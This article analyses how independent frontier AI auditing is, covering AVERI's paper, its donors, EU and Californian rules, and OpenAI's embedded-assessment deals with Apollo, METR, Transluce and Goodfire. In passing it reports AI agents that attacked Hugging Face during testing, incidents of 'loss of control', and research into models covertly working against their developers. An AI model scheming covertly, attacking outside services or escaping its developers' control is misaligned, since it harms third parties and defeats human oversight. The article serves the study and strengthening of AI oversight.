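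*Frontier AI Auditing* also grades audits from 1 to 4 by how much confidence they can support. At level 1, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more internal information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, according to the paper. The grades would help readers see that even a fully independent auditor can have too little information to detect a lie.

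The paper calls for urgent study of alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, but none of these alternatives is among its main recommendations. Its list of what auditors must disclose includes financial relationships but not friendships or shared donors. An accreditation body could add personal ties later, but it would have to decide how close a friendship must be to count.

AVERI has many of the ties found elsewhere in the field. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage told The Decoder that these employees "know where the bodies are buried". METR would now refuse donations from them. AVERI accepts free use of models from their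 developers but does not take cash from them (TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026)).

These ties are less worrying at AVERI, which studies how audits should work, than they would be at an organisation that approves particular models. The AI Underwriting Company, where two of the paper's authors work, has the clearest commercial interest. The paper recommends that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy from frontier companies, which could bring business to an AI insurer. Other authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would presumably apply for accreditation. They know the practical problems well, but an accreditation scheme designed by existing evaluators could make it hard for new ones to enter. The paper notes that its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

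### Laws and the White House accord

Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR found no such laws in force in September 2026 and reported that the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI make a firmer commitment to appoint qualified, independent external evaluators for models that could pose very large-scale risks. They may go without if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. A shortage of qualified evaluators can therefore excuse a company from using one. The company chooses the evaluator, and the criteria for being qualified cover skill, information security and confidentiality, but not friendships or donors.

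Two Californian bills took different approaches in the versions considered in 2025. SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Developers could have chosen which approved body to apply to. Unless the state withdrew approval from lenient bodies, that choice would have encouraged developers to seek them out, which *Frontier AI Auditing* aims to prevent. Fathom, one of AVERI's donors, has campaigned for laws like SB 813. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report them for misconduct. The register would have helped the public find out who had audited badly, but would not have changed who selects the auditor.

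The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these. Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on its safety practices, but the promise is voluntary, so the company decides whom to invite. CNBC pointed out that the accord left open how evaluators would be funded, what access they would have and whom they would report to. Either a METR team with employee-like access or a consultant who spent a week reading documents might satisfy the accord. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators needed "a viable business model".

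### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised more than the accord required. In September, Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company would do the same.

By late November Anthropic had largely done so for METR, whose team can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic's first announced partner was Accenture. NPR reported that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest from Accenture's existing business with Anthropic.

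OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI agrees the models, periods and questions, and selects the staff Apollo may speak to |
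| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | The first assessment covers that run only, and the scope of a second is still under negotiation |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

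Transluce has published its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff will work at OpenAI with a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. They will read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier training and tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

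OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and may screen them for conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since a person with shares in a competitor should not see OpenAI's secrets. But the company under review should not alone decide which reviewers are biased, because it could treat past criticism of OpenAI as a conflict. A better arrangement would let OpenAI veto people only on security grounds and have someone else decide on conflicts.

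Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a bigger restriction, because some of the most important findings may concern models the public cannot use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on findings left out of the published report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, and will report which of its requests OpenAI refused.

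Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for security, for technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so simply because the material is unfavourable (Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026)). It made the same promise about redactions. Those promises will be hard to enforce because an embarrassing document may also contain a real secret. Apollo can at least explain how missing material affects its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential to the pilot.

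A more unusual rule lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company hold back a true statement that no document supports. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance may contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a manager quietly.

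Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

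OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce's agreement gives that expectation some support, because both sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI has not yet met Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the four projects worthwhile but pointed out that none would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Amodei had listed that kind of check as the first task for embedded evaluators.

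Goodfire will help OpenAI find and fix faults in its models, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another such offer gives it more reason to please OpenAI than an ordinary fee would.

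Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor. Some difference is sensible, because a study of training data needs different access from a study of safety tests. But separate negotiations also let a company find out which evaluator will accept the weakest terms. The four assessors could have asked for a common minimum, such as free choice of whom to interview, and negotiated the rest separately. California sued OpenAI the same week over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control". If the case proceeds, a court could order OpenAI to produce records that its invited assessors can only request.

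### Would strict rules exclude the people who know most?

The main objection to strict rules on ties is that hardly anyone would qualify. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, said that evaluators need expertise, and "that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed" with those of people at the companies.

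The number of people a rule excludes depends on its wording. Suppose 48 people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and each of four AI companies used to employ a different 12 of them. A rule against anyone who has ever worked for an AI company would exclude all 48. A rule that barred people only from evaluating their own former employer would leave 36 available for each company. If that bar ended two years after a person left, and departures were spread evenly over the past eight years, only three of the 12 would still be barred, leaving 45 available for each company.

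Waiting periods suit past jobs better than friendships or marriages, which do not weaken at a predictable rate. For these ties, an evaluator can move the employee concerned to another project. If evaluators also require staff to wait a year after an evaluation before joining an AI company, those staff give up a year of much higher pay. Evaluators already struggle to compete for staff and might have to offer higher salaries to make up for this.

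Teams that mix insiders and outsiders partly address both shared beliefs and scarce expertise. Suppose five insiders assess a model, their errors have equal variance, and any two have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated opinions, they count as about 1.7 independent reviewers. Now suppose two outsiders replace two of the insiders. The outsiders know less about AI, so their errors have twice the variance, but those errors are unrelated to anyone else's. The average of the five estimates is then as precise as that of 2.5 independent insiders. The less expert team does better, provided that the outsiders form their own judgements rather than defer to the insiders.

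Bloomfield himself is one such outsider, having worked in nuclear safety before he evaluated AI for the British government. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, pointed out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can do some of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack skills a job needs. A consortium also makes it easier for a member with a conflict of interest to step aside without depriving the team of all its knowledge of AI.

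Training new evaluators will take longer, and the trainees will learn mostly from people already in the field. If the same donors choose them and the same researchers teach them, the number of evaluators could double without adding much independent opinion. Courses at universities or accident investigation bodies would bring in people with different habits and personal ties, though these trainees would need access to real models and records to learn the work properly.

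The shortage of experts is a weaker objection to rules that bind the companies. Letting evaluators interview staff privately, giving them 20 working days or allowing them to publish without approval would not disqualify any experts, and might attract some who now refuse to work under the companies' terms.
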